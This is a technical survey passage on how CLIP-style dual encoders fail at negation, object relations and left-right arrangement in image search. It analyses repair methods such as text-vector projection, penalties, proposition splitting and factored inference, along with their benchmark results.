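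Call the caption vectors $t_0$ and $t_1$, and split them into their average, $m=(t_0+t_1)/2$, and half their difference, $d=(t_0-t_1)/2$. The average holds what the captions share (a man, a whiteboard), and the difference holds what separates them. For the first caption, the right image's lead is

$$s(I_0,T_0)-s(I_1,T_0)=(v_0-v_1)^{\top}m+(v_0-v_1)^{\top}d$$

For the second caption, the right image is $I_1$, and its lead is the same except for a minus sign on the first term. If one photograph shows the man and the board more clearly, the first term favours it for both captions. Both searches succeed only if the second term is larger than the absolute value of the first. As with "X" and "not X", the shared part cancels when the model chooses between captions for a single image.

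CLIP chose the right caption for both images in 31.0% of the sets, but the right image for both captions in only 11.25%. Random scores would give 25% on each measure. In 60% of the sets where CLIP failed to choose both images correctly, the second term had the right sign but was too small. That figure overstates CLIP's ability, since a random second term would have the right sign half the time.

Anudeep and Poddar then removed the shared part *m* from both image vectors. They prove that this leaves every choice between captions unchanged, and that any set with both captions chosen correctly then has both images chosen correctly too. The share of sets with all four choices correct rose from 9.0% to 31.0%. Random scores would give 25% after the same correction, so CLIP's vectors contain only a little usable information about these relations. Results were better for colours: on ColorSwap, the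 share rose from 12.0% to 35.7% for CLIP and from 37.0% to 67.3% for a large SigLIP model.

A search engine can't apply this correction directly, because the user supplies only one of the two captions. When the researchers estimated the shared part from two retrieved captions, the score rose by about five points, but with sixteen the results were worse than with no correction. Corrections that treat every query alike added less than one point.

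### Left and right

For "left of" and "right of", even the sign of the second term is close to random. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable*, tested ten encoders, three of them SigLIP 2 models, on photographs of two objects. They had each model rank a photograph against its own mirror image, which contains the same objects at the same size with left and right exchanged. If *FI* is the mirror image of *I* and *v* gives an image's vector, the model ranks the original higher exactly when

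$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v(I)-v(FI)\right)^{\top}t>0$$

Some models preferred unmirrored photographs regardless of the caption, so the researchers corrected for this using the opposite caption. After the correction, all ten models scored at chance, between 47% and 51%.

The image vectors did contain information about left and right. A linear classifier trained on the difference between a photograph's vector and its mirror image's distinguished left from right 77% to 99% of the time. But the captions' vectors didn't point in the direction that separates the two arrangements. To check whether the wording was at fault, the researchers searched a million captions for a pair that would work. They found one for only one of the ten models, and that pair was right about 68% of the time.

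More training on relations didn't solve this either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, some entirely on captions with relations, and fine-tuned three others on 256,000 pairs. None could use the relation in its ordinary scores. Similarly, CS-CLIP's accuracy on What's Up, the source of these photographs, rose only from 41.4% to 43.5%.

In more cluttered photographs, the image vector seems to lose the relation. Classifiers trained on the single vector for the whole image did no better than chance on pictures from VSR, a test of spatial statements about COCO photographs. The separate vectors for small squares of the image still contained enough information to get 72% to 75% right. A better text encoder could not recover information missing from the final image vector.

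Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore use those separate vectors to compute, without any training, a second vector that records where things are in the picture. The system stores this beside the ordinary one. On an index of 118,287 images, the second vector raised how often the models ranked an image with the right arrangement above one with the reverse from 51–53% to 81–96%. Among 21 candidates with the same kinds of object, Recall@1 rose from 5%, which is chance, to between 37% and 75%. The ranking doesn't change for queries that name no relation.

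## What a single text vector can and cannot exclude

When a search for "no traffic light" returns images with traffic lights, the text encoder may have learned the wrong vector, or the right vector may not exist. If no vector could exclude an object, further training of dual encoders couldn't fix this. *Know-Thy-Not* (October 2026) comes close to claiming that no such vector exists, arguing that a single text vector can at best ignore an excluded object and can never lower an image's score because the object is present. The argument provides a useful condition for successful exclusion, but it doesn't prove that a single vector can't meet it.

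### The argument for a limit

*Know-Thy-Not* treats every vector as a sum of concepts. Each concept, such as "car" or "traffic light", has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The *activation* $\alpha_c(I)$ is how far the vector of image *I* extends along the direction of concept *c*, and the *text coefficient* $\beta_c(T)$ is the same quantity for text *T*. The score is then

$$s(I,T)=\sum_c \alpha_c(I)\,\beta_c(T)$$

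The paper assumes that an activation is positive when the object is in the picture and zero when it isn't. The activation is never negative, because a photograph cannot show the opposite of an object such as a traffic light.

Take the query "a car is present but no traffic light" and two photographs that are alike except that one includes a traffic light. All the other concepts cancel, and the lead of the right image is

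$$s(I_{\text{without}},T)-s(I_{\text{with}},T)=-\alpha_{\text{light}}(I_{\text{with}})\,\beta_{\text{light}}(T)$$

Suppose the traffic light has an activation of 0.2 in the wrong image. If the text coefficient is 0.15, because the query mentions traffic lights, the right image trails by 0.03. With a coefficient of 0, the two images tie. The right image ranks first only if the coefficient is negative. At −0.1, for example, it leads by 0.02. The paper calls a zero coefficient *dilution* and a negative coefficient *rejection*.

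Its theorem shows that matching captions to the images they describe does not teach a text vector to reject a concept. Contrastive training pulls a caption's vector towards those images. None of the images described by "a car but no traffic light" contains a traffic light, so their average activation for that concept is zero. The strength of the match is the sum, over all concepts, of the text coefficient times the average activation. The traffic-light term is therefore zero whatever its coefficient is, and making the coefficient negative does not improve the match. Because the vector has length one, any length along the traffic-light direction also leaves less for "car", so the best coefficient is exactly zero.

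### What the proof leaves out

The theorem covers only half of what contrastive training does. The loss also pushes each caption away from the other images in the batch, and some of those may contain a traffic light. For one caption with the true image $I_i$, a training step moves the text vector in the direction

$$v_i-\sum_j w_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the vector of image *j* in the batch and $w_j$ is the share of the caption's total weight that falls on it. If the traffic-light coefficient is currently zero, the step changes it in proportion to

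$$0-\sum_j w_j\,\alpha_{\text{light}}(I_j)$$

This is negative whenever any image in the batch contains a traffic light. The repelling part of the loss therefore pushes towards rejection, so the paper's broader claim that contrastive training provides no such signal is wrong.

However, the push is usually tiny. If the batch includes the same street with a traffic light, and that image takes half the weight, the expression is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. In a random batch, all the wrong images together might take 1% of the weight. If one-fiftieth of that falls on images with a traffic light, the result is −0.00004, which is 2,500 times weaker. Random batches create this problem for every decisive clause, and it comes from the training data rather than the geometry.

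The conclusion in the paper's Appendix A that hard negatives don't help is based on approximating the text encoder as a sum of one vector per word. Under this approximation, the model should learn a general shift for "without" that is the same for every object, because training captions of the form "A without B" always contain "without", while any particular object is rarely the excluded one. But a sum of word vectors is the same for "a cat without a dog" and "a dog without a cat" regardless of training, so the approximation already rules out hard negatives teaching the model to distinguish them. A transformer, however, can combine "without" with the noun that follows it.

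The evidence on real encoders is mixed. CoN-CLIP collapsed its negated sentences to nearly a single point, which matches the prediction in the appendix. In ordinary CLIP, Alshehri and colleagues found that "not" shifts the text vector in similar but not identical directions for different objects, so the shift could combine a large general part with a part specific to each object. On average, it lowers the scores of images that show the object, but only slightly, which is too little to reject them.

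Appendix A also calculates how strongly a vector of length one could exclude every concept absent from an image. With 10,000 concepts, four of them present with coefficients of 0.4, the coefficient on each absent concept could be no lower than about −0.006. This limit is correct but irrelevant to the example query, which excludes only traffic lights. A vector with coefficients of 0.8 for "car", −0.6 for "traffic light" and zero for everything else has length one, and it gives the right image in the example a lead of 0.12.

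Editing the text vector can produce such a coefficient without any training. If *n* is the direction of the excluded concept, the edited vector is

$$t'=t-\lambda\,(t^{\top}n)\,n$$

A *λ* of 1 removes the vector's entire projection onto *n*, leaving a coefficient of zero. A larger *λ* makes the coefficient negative, because the correction multiplies the original by (1 − *λ*). *Know-Thy-Not* says in its main text that corrections of this type can only reach zero, but its Appendix C describes rerunning one with a *λ* of 1.9, which turns a coefficient of 0.15 into −0.135. That method then adds a neutral text vector, which may raise the coefficient again, but using a single vector does not require this step.

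### Two other proofs

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, asked whether any placement of unit vectors could satisfy a list of reasonable conditions. Three of them concern negation:

- "Not X" is less similar to "X" than to any other text.
- An image of X matches "not X" less well than it matches another text.
- "Not X" and "not Y" are more similar to each other than "X" and "Y" are.

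The last condition exists because "not a cat" and "not a car" are both true of almost everything, while "cat" and "car" have nothing in common. The researchers show that their other requirements force the vector for "not X" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "X". But reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not X" and "not Y" are exactly as similar as "X" and "Y", and the last condition fails.

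The contradiction is between two negated texts, but a search compares texts with images, so "not a cat" never has to resemble "not a car". For a query that only excludes cats, the exact opposite of the "cat" vector works very well because it ranks the images least like cats first. The proof therefore shows that no space of this kind can represent all the relations among negated sentences, but it does not show that a single vector can't exclude an object.

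The same paper proves that unit vectors can't record which colour belongs to which object, but the proof assumes that an attribute shifts the vector in the same direction for every object. Real encoders evidently don't work this way, since classifiers recovered the pairings from CLIP's image vectors of simple scenes with 96% accuracy.

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) offers a shorter proof that no vector can score all images without cats above all images with cats by a fixed margin, but the proof works only if cat images must score at least zero. It picks many non-cat images with almost nothing in common. One vector can't have a high score with all of them, so the lowest score among them can't be much above zero. The proof treats this as a contradiction, but cat images can have negative scores, since rankings depend only on differences between scores. If cat images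 score −0.2 and the others score 0, the margin is 0.2.

A single vector can penalise an object but still can't exclude it outright, because in a dot product a strong match on one concept can make up for a failure on another. For example, the vector with 0.8 for "car" and −0.6 for "traffic light" gives 0.12 to a photograph with a small car (activation 0.15) and no traffic light. It gives 0.16 to one with a large car (0.35) and a traffic light (0.2), which therefore ranks first. A more negative coefficient for "traffic light" would reverse this order, but it would also leave less weight for "car".

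### Removing the concept from the text vector

Aggarwal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing what's not there*, a conference paper from Honda's research division, edit the text vector and leave CLIP unchanged. They noticed that adding the vectors for "cat" and "flower" gives roughly the vector for "cat and flower", but that simple subtraction doesn't work in reverse. Their explanation is that CLIP's text vectors share a large component that carries no particular meaning, and subtracting one text from another removes it. The method has four steps:

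1. Use grammatical rules to find the negated words, such as "flower" in "a cat but not a flower".
2. Encode the full caption and the negated words separately.
3. Subtract a multiple of the caption's projection onto the vector for the negated words.
4. Add an *anchor*, a neutral vector that restores the shared component.

*Seeing What's Not There* reports that the average score on NegBench's multiple-choice questions rose from 25.5% to 67.0%, and retrieval from 50.9% to 56.1%.

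One test of the correction used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The model had to choose among captions of the form "This image does not depict a truck", one for each class. Plain CLIP picked the caption naming the object in the picture 89.8% of the time, and the corrected version did so 10.2% of the time. A model that understood the captions would almost never pick this one, because it is the only false option, so its score would be close to zero. A score of 10% is what we would expect if the correction had erased the object's name, which is dilution. The researchers nevertheless take the score as good understanding of negation because it equals random chance.

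*SpaceVLM* starts with two texts, one for what the query wants and one for what it excludes. Around each text's vector, it draws a cap on the sphere of unit vectors, containing everything above a chosen cosine similarity. It then looks for the middle of the region that is inside the first cap and outside the second. If *a* and *n* are the vectors for the wanted and excluded texts, *θ* is the angle between them and *ρ* is the angular radius of the caps, the search vector is

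$$d=\frac{\sin(\rho+\theta/2)\,a-\sin(\rho-\theta/2)\,n}{\sin\theta}$$

One equation in the paper has a plus sign in place of the minus, but the pseudocode subtracts, and only subtraction fits the description.

The formula turns *a* directly away from *n* by an angle of *ρ* − *θ*/2. If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and the caps have a threshold of 0.90, the vector turns by about 7 degrees. Its similarity to the excluded text drops to 0.72, while its similarity to the wanted text is still 0.99. If the two texts are less similar than about 0.62, the caps no longer overlap and the formula turns the vector towards the excluded text instead.

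The final query in *SpaceVLM* is a single vector, compared with each image by a single dot product. Its results therefore suggest that the limits of a single vector aren't strict, although the paper presents the method as a way around them. On NegBench's negated COCO queries, the method raised Recall@5 from 47.9% to 55.1% with CLIP, slightly above the 54.8% for ordinary captions, and from 57.2% to 68.9% with SigLIP 2. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues call the method training-free, although they used small parts of NegBench to fine-tune the language model that splits the captions and tuned the threshold for each dataset.

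### A penalty computed from the image

The method in *Know-Thy-Not* also projects out the excluded concept, with a *λ* of 1. It then checks each image for the excluded object and subtracts a penalty:

$$s(I,T)=v^{\top}t'-w\,p(I)$$

$$p(I)=\sigma\big(50\,(v^{\top}n-\tau)\big)-\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(50\,(v^{\top}a-\tau)\big)$$

Here *v* is the image's vector, while *n* and *a* are the text vectors for the excluded and wanted concepts. The function *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold *τ* is the image's average similarity to the wanted concepts, so the penalty takes effect when the picture resembles "traffic light" about as much as it resembles "car". A fixed threshold would work worse because some images score high with every text. The second term is meant to prevent false alarms when the two concepts are related, as with cats and dogs. But if the query has only one wanted concept, *τ*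 equals $v^{\top}a$ and the second term is always 0.25, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

To test the method, the researchers built COCO-Confusion, in which every candidate image contains the wanted object and only some contain the excluded one. They used the object labels of 5,000 COCO images and kept a pair of objects if at least ten images showed both and at least ten showed only the wanted one. They checked the labels with an object detector. The benchmark has 950 queries like "A car is present but no traffic light" and 1,740 with two wanted objects. Each query has its own small set of candidates.

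The measure is *mean average precision*. For each correct image, it computes the share of correct images among those ranked at or above that image's position. It averages these shares within each query, then across queries. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Method | CLIP, one wanted object | CLIP, two | SigLIP 2, one | SigLIP 2, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 63.2 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 59.8 |
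| Projection | 73.2 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 69.8 |
| Projection and penalty | 82.8 | 75.2 | 87.1 | 79.3 |

The CLIP model here is the small ViT-B/32, and the SigLIP 2 model is the largest one tested. NegationCLIP has a retrained text encoder but still produces one vector per query. It scored 72.9% with one wanted object, almost the same as projection.

These percentages look better than they are. According to the paper, 20% to 50% of the images in each set contain the excluded object, so a random order would score about 50% to 80%. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so we can't tell how far 73.2% is above chance or whether 63.2% is below it. The penalty's lead over projection is more informative because both methods ranked the same images.

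That lead doesn't show that a second score is necessary, though. Without the switch, subtracting a penalty would be the same as editing the text vector:

$$v^{\top}t'-w\,(v^{\top}n)=v^{\top}(t'-w\,n)$$

The penalty can therefore do more than a single vector only because of the switch and the threshold for each image. Measuring their contribution would require comparing the method with a single vector that has a clearly negative coefficient. The projection baseline, which is supposed to use a *λ* of 1.9, should have provided that comparison. But for the largest SigLIP 2 model, the paper reports exactly the same three scores for this baseline as for its own projection with a *λ* of 1, so the two may have been the same run.

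The penalty also gets weaker as the collection grows, because its weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of candidates. Suppose two photographs, one with a traffic light and one without, both have a similarity of 0.25 to "car", but their similarities to "traffic light" are 0.24 and 0.18. The penalty separates them by 0.035 among 100 candidates, by 0.005 among 5,000 and by 0.0003 among a million. In a large archive, the ranking would depend almost entirely on the projection. This may be one reason the method added only 3.7 points to projection's Recall@5 on negated COCO queries, although such collections also contain few images that test the negation. Using the penalty to re-rank a short list would avoid the problem.

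### Learned penalties and other training spaces

*Not Just What's There* introduces CLIPGlasses, which learns both what to penalise and how strongly. One module, the Lens, takes hidden states from the first three layers of CLIP's text encoder along with the final text vector. It learns to output the vector of the negated object on its own, so that "no dog" yields something close to "This image shows a dog". A second module, the Frame, looks at the text and the image and outputs a strength *λ* between 0 and 1. The score is

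$$s=s_{\text{CLIP}}-M\,\lambda\,\max(s_{\text{neg}},0)$$

where $s_{\text{neg}}$ is the image's match with the Lens's output. *M* is 1 if a small classifier detects a negation in the text and 0 otherwise, so ordinary queries keep their CLIP scores. Since *λ* depends on the image, the system has to run the Frame for every image it scores.

CLIPGlasses scored 96.56% on CC-Neg, the set it was trained on, compared with 99.70% for CoN-CLIP. On NegBench's COCO questions, CLIPGlasses scored 34.51% and CoN-CLIP scored 25.70%. CLIPGlasses therefore transfers better than CoN-CLIP, but both scored below the original CLIP, which scored 39.2% on those questions in tests by Alhamoud and colleagues.

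Another approach changes the shape of the space. HANCLIP, by Le and colleagues, trains with distances in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, because a general concept can sit near the centre with many specific ones further out. One loss pulls an image towards a true caption that contains negation words and pushes it away from false negated captions. A second loss compares the directions between captions, so that the two true versions lie in a similar direction from the false one.

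HANCLIP's loss can push the caption "a woman without a dog" away from an image of a woman with a dog, which lowers that caption's coefficient for "dog". The theorem in *Know-Thy-Not* leaves out this push. Even so, HANCLIP gained little on multiple-choice questions, and the reported averages don't separate the effect of the hyperbolic distance from that of the new captions. Kang and colleagues say there is no conclusive evidence that earlier hyperbolic versions of CLIP resolve its ambiguities.

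Kang and colleagues themselves stopped using a single vector. Their method compares every text token with every small square of the image, and a small neural network turns the resulting 30-by-197 grid of similarities into a score. For words like "above", the method replaces the row of similarities with a fixed pattern that the network can learn to recognise. With about 20,000 training examples, the method raised accuracy on the spatial test What's Up from 30.5% to 63.7%, but it raised the score on NegBench's COCO questions only from 41.5% to 48.6%. Accuracy at classifying flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. A search system would also have to store 197 vectors per image and run the network on each image.

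### Searching for what remains

The simplest repair is to delete the negated phrase and search for the rest. Pokhrel and colleagues (November 2026) build on this in a method called NAES. For "a kitchen with no toaster", it searches for "a kitchen" with two different prompts and combines the two rankings. It then adjusts the scores of the top 50 images under each prompt:

$$A'=A+0.3\,(c-e)\,g$$

*A* is the image's match with "a kitchen", *e* is its match with "a photo of a toaster", and *c* is a reference level that separates images with an object from images without it. The researchers estimated *c* from 300,000 web images labelled by an object detector. The factor *g* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the adjustment when the image matches "a kitchen" poorly.

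A query such as "no giraffe" names only an object to exclude. For such a query, NAES measures how strongly each image, or any of 13 crops from it, matches the object, and ranks the images with the weakest matches first. A single vector pointing away from "giraffe" would rank images the same way, but without using the crops.

The table gives percent recall on NegBench's negated COCO queries. All the methods use OpenAI's small CLIP model. *Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) introduces SpaceVLM-DRC, a version of SpaceVLM that adjusts the strength of the repulsion for each query. PeakPatch corrects CLIP's scores with information from CLIP's intermediate layers.

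| Method | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full query | 25.0 | 47.9 |
| CLIP, negated phrase deleted | 29.4 | 53.6 |
| The same, with two prompts | 31.7 | 54.9 |
| NAES (two prompts and the adjustment) | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| SpaceVLM | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| SpaceVLM-DRC | 30.2 | 54.9 |
| PeakPatch | 31.4 | 56.9 |

Deleting the negated phrase accounts for most of the improvement in every case. SpaceVLM's geometry adds another 0.5 points of Recall@1, and NAES's check for the excluded object adds 1.5. On video, the check adds 0.2 points, which could be chance. These small differences don't show that penalties are useless, because few images in this collection fit the rest of the description but contain the excluded object. In a search among near-identical images, deleting the phrase would remove the decisive clause and leave the choice to chance.

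### When the parser picks the wrong words

Projection, SpaceVLM, the penalty in *Know-Thy-Not* and NAES all need a program to extract the excluded concept from the query. Aggarwal and colleagues use hand-written rules, which fail on sentences like "A large, decorative, but clearly not present, table." *Know-Thy-Not* uses spaCy, a standard grammar parser, with a list of cues such as "no", "without" and "free of". SpaceVLM uses a seven-billion-parameter language model, and NAES uses a small network trained on 181,734 artificial sentences. CLIPGlasses extracts the concept from the text embedding instead, and HANCLIP needs no extraction.

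If the parser misses the negation, the system uses the plain model and is as likely to return images of the unwanted object as it would be without the parser. It is worse if the parser extracts the wrong words, because the system penalises images that show something the user may have asked for.

Pokhrel and colleagues compared several parsers with human annotations. NAES's parser correctly identified whether a caption was positive, negative or both 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% for spaCy. It marked the exact negated phrase in 72.4% of cases, compared with 44.5% for spaCy. But spaCy was better at marking the excluded object alone, with exact matches in 54.9% of cases compared with 45.6%. Recall on a sample of COCO queries was the same with automatic parsing as with the human annotations. Boundary errors apparently matter little on these queries, which usually exclude one common object.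 Longer descriptions with several negations would be a harder test.

Even a perfect parser can't help when the query denies something other than an object's presence. The right picture for "a fruit not in a bowl" may show a bowl beside the fruit, and penalizing bowls would lower that picture's score. The same would happen with "he is not holding the marker" if the marker is lying on the table. Pokhrel and colleagues state that evidence of an object's presence doesn't settle claims about attributes, events or relations.

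### Different models with the same name

Plain CLIP scores 24.4% on NegBench's COCO questions in *Know-Thy-Not* and 39.2% in the original results from Alhamoud and colleagues. Both papers describe the model as CLIP ViT-B/32, but *Know-Thy-Not* uses weights trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, while the higher score comes from OpenAI's weights. Pokhrel and colleagues tested both versions and got 24.8% with the LAION-2B weights and 39.3% with OpenAI's, so the weights explain the gap. On negated retrieval, the LAION-2B version does better, with a Recall@5 of 57.3% compared with 47.9% for OpenAI's.

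The choice of baseline can therefore add or remove 15 points of apparent improvement. With the LAION-2B weights, the penalty method reaches 79.5% on the COCO questions and NAES reaches 82.4%, but NAES does so by comparing the objects named in all four answer options. A search has only one query, and without the answer options NAES scores 74.6%, below the penalty method. On negated COCO retrieval, where neither method uses other captions, NAES leads by 64.7% to 62.0%. The NAES study did not include COCO-Confusion, so there is no direct comparison on images that differ in the excluded object.

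## Splitting the description into propositions and scoring each

The search-time repairs for negation divide a query into what the picture should show and what it should not. A more general approach divides the whole description into propositions, scores each one against every image and combines the scores. "There is no text" would get its own score instead of sharing a vector with the man and the marker. This works only if the split is right, the model can score each clause accurately on its own, and good scores on the other clauses can't make up for a failed one.

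Li and colleagues built NDCR on this idea in 2023. They designed it for ImageCoDe's sets of ten near-identical images.

### How NDCR works

NDCR's *proposition generator* builds on BART, a language model that turns one text into another. BART's encoder processes the description, and ten initially random vectors gather information from the encoder's output through attention. A small network predicts how many propositions the description contains, and NDCR keeps that many vectors. BART can also turn each of these vectors into a sentence, but only so that people can inspect the split. The researchers trained the generator on 203,000 complex texts paired with simpler sentences, without any images.

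A scoring module then multiplies each proposition vector by each image's vector, which comes from a fine-tuned CLIP encoder. A small transformer compares the results across the ten images. Because a proposition may lose information when taken out of context, a network called the *modifier* adds information from OFA, a cross-encoder, about how well the full description fits each image. The module then gives every image a score for every proposition.

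The *negation module* takes the internal state behind each proposition's scores and produces a second state, which is supposed to represent the opposite proposition. It does this for every proposition, whether or not the text contains a "no". For "there is no text", it should therefore produce the scores for "there is text". It has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=\sum_{z}\max\left(0.2-\mathrm{KL}(p_z^{-},p_z^{+}),\,0\right)$$

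Here $p_z^{+}$ is the distribution of proposition *z*'s weight over the ten images, and $p_z^{-}$ is the distribution for its supposed opposite. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The loss is zero once the difference reaches 0.2.

An "opposite" can avoid the penalty by differing from the proposition, even if it doesn't negate it. Suppose a proposition puts half its weight on one image and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. An "opposite" that puts 90% on the same image has a divergence of 0.37, so it incurs no penalty, even though it favours that image more strongly than the proposition does.

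Finally, a *learned conjunction* combines the states for the propositions and their opposites into one score per image, weighting them with attention guided by the full description. NDCR mixes this score with a weighted sum of the separate proposition scores.

The main loss trains all of these scores, including the score of each single proposition, to pick the target image. But a proposition such as "a man stands at a whiteboard" may be true of all ten images, so its score can single out the target only by using information that the modifier supplies from the rest of the description.

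### What each part of NDCR adds

NDCR picked the right image for 34.1% of the test descriptions, compared with 29.9% for the best earlier model, a fine-tuned CLIP. The official test labels aren't public, so eight people relabelled the test set for the experiments on NDCR's individual parts. The table gives percent accuracy on those labels. The CLIP and OFA versions include a module that compares the ten images.

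| Model | All | Video frames | Static pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 27.6 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| OFA, fine-tuned | 30.0 | 23.6 | 54.6 |
| NDCR, complete | 32.8 | 25.7 | 59.2 |
| Logical part only (negation and conjunction) | 32.4 | 25.3 | 59.3 |
| Logical part without negation | 32.0 | 25.3 | 57.3 |
| Proposition scores, averaged | 31.6 | 24.5 | 58.3 |
| The same, without the modifier | 19.3 | 16.4 | 30.3 |

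OFA is the fairest comparison because NDCR contains it. NDCR beats OFA by 2.8 points, but some of that lead may come from combining OFA with CLIP's image encoder. A control that combined the two models without splitting the text would show how much.

The negation module adds 0.4 points, or about nine descriptions out of 2,306. It adds 2.0 points on static pictures and nothing on video. If the module helped with negation, we would expect a larger gain on video, where negated descriptions are more than three times as common. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the gain could be due to chance.

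Removing the modifier cuts accuracy from 31.6% to 19.3%, well below that of a fine-tuned CLIP given the whole description. Splitting therefore hurt accuracy badly until the modifier restored the context. Lost context may not be the only cause of the drop, though. Li and colleagues note that BART's proposition vectors and the image vectors are distributed differently, which makes them hard to compare, and the modifier also helps compensate for this.

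The researchers also counted correct answers by the number of propositions that the generator found.

| Propositions | Descriptions | CLIP | OFA | Propositions averaged | NDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 27 | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| 2 | 863 | 264 | 299 | 297 | 304 |
| 3 | 1,239 | 302 | 340 | 364 | 380 |
| 4 | 126 | 41 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

NDCR got 49 more descriptions right than OFA, and descriptions with three propositions account for 40 of those 49. On descriptions with four propositions, NDCR did worse than CLIP, and on those with five it got two fewer right than OFA. Only 142 descriptions have more than three propositions, which is too few to tell whether NDCR's advantage grows with the number of propositions, as it should if splitting solved the problem of many clauses.

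### The two case studies

Li and colleagues illustrate their diagnosis with two test examples. In one, the generator split the description into three propositions. The propositions' scores contained errors, and averaging the scores led to the wrong image, while the logical part found the right one.

The other example has two propositions and includes the clause "there is no text". The researchers write that both pretrained models and NDCR's own proposition scoring easily ignore "pivotal text information" of this kind. Giving the clause a separate vector apparently did not prevent this.

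Two selected examples can't show how often this happens. Showing why the model chose the wrong image would require a test such as deleting the clause. The later experiments on negation are much better evidence for the diagnosis than anything in the NDCR paper.

### Mean, product and minimum

The simplest ways to combine the clause scores are to take their mean, product or minimum. In the invented examples below, each clause score lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability that the clause is true. The three scores are for the man at the whiteboard, the marker and the absence of text. In the last three columns, the first number is for the correct image, which shows a blank board, and the second is for the image with handwriting on the board.

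| Case | Blank board | Handwriting | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear handwriting | 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.60, 0.25 |
| B: faint handwriting | 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.60, 0.45 |
| C: marker partly hidden | 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.68 | 0.36, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.45 |

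In case A, the wrong photograph has the higher mean score despite the failed clause because the man and the marker are clearer in it, and each clause has only a third of the weight. In a description with ten clauses, a drop from 1 to 0 in one clause's score would lower the mean by just 0.1.

A very low score reduces the product much more, so the product gets case A right. In case B, the writing is faint and the clause still scores 0.45, which the other two clauses can outweigh. The minimum gets this case right because it depends only on the weakest clause. For the same reason, it fails in case C, where one detail in the correct photograph is hard to see.

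All three rules fail if the model gives the violated clause a high score. CLIP would often give "there is no text" a high score for an image that contains text, because "not" and "no" shift its text vector too little to reverse a ranking. The system therefore has to score "text" and invert the result.

Averaging has a further weakness when the clause scores are plain cosine similarities with the whole image. If *v* is the image vector and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ are the vectors of the *M* clauses, then

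$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v^{\top}t_j=v^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}t_j\right)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary search with a single text vector, the average of the clause vectors. Splitting the description can change which vector the system uses, but a single vector could still produce the same ranking. To produce rankings that a single vector can't, a system needs a nonlinear step, such as taking the minimum of the clause scores, converting similarities to probabilities, or choosing a different part of the image for each clause.

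NAES, a method by Pokhrel and colleagues, deletes the negation from a query and searches for what remains. When a query contains only denials, such as "no chair and no table", it takes the minimum of their scores, so strong evidence of either object lowers the result. For a query like "a kitchen with no toaster", it applies a small correction that works more like a weighted mean.

That correction can be too weak. The researchers replaced a wrong answer in NegBench's COCO questions with a false caption that correctly says one visible object is present but denies that another is. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 60.2% when NAES scored each caption independently, and from 78.7% to 60.0% when it also used the other answer options. The match with the correctly named object often outweighed the false denial.

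### Factored inference

Alshehri and colleagues use a rule between the mean and the minimum. Their approach, *factored inference*, leaves the encoders unchanged and works at search time, whereas CS-CLIP uses short units only in training. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, lists the concepts in the query, marks the negated ones and identifies whether "and" or "or" connects them.
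2. CLIP scores the image against each concept separately. A sigmoid function converts each similarity *s* to a presence score $p=\sigma(30(s-0.22))$, so a similarity of 0.22 becomes 0.5.
3. For a negated concept, the method replaces *p* with 1 − *p*.
4. It combines the *m* results and uses the outcome to correct CLIP's score for the whole query.

The combining rule is the *power mean*:

$$M_{\gamma}(p)=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

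With a *γ* of 1, this is the ordinary mean. It approaches the minimum as *γ* becomes very negative and the maximum as *γ* becomes very large. The researchers use −1 for "and" and 10 for "or". In the whiteboard examples, a *γ* of −1 ranks cases A and C correctly and gets case B wrong by only 0.003.

The corrected score is

$$s'=s+\frac{1}{30}\left(\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{logic}})-\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{mean}})\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

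Here *s* is CLIP's score for the whole query, $p_{\text{logic}}$ is the power mean after step 3, and $p_{\text{mean}}$ is the plain mean of the presence scores before any inversion. The correction measures how much the logical result differs from a count of the concepts mentioned.

For the query "a whiteboard and no text", suppose photographs of a blank whiteboard and a handwritten one both have a similarity of 0.25 to "whiteboard", but similarities of 0.19 and 0.25, respectively, to "text". The correction then adds 0.030 to the blank board's score and subtracts 0.042 from the other's. If CLIP's original scores were 0.300 and 0.310, they become 0.330 and 0.268, and the blank board ranks first.

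To test the method, Alshehri and colleagues built FACTOR-Bench, whose main part has 1,100 examples. Each example pairs an image with two captions, which often name the same objects but connect them differently, such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". CLIP chose the correct caption 58.3% of the time, NegationCLIP 73.2% and the corrected CLIP 85.5%. The correction raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 65.0% to 90.7%.

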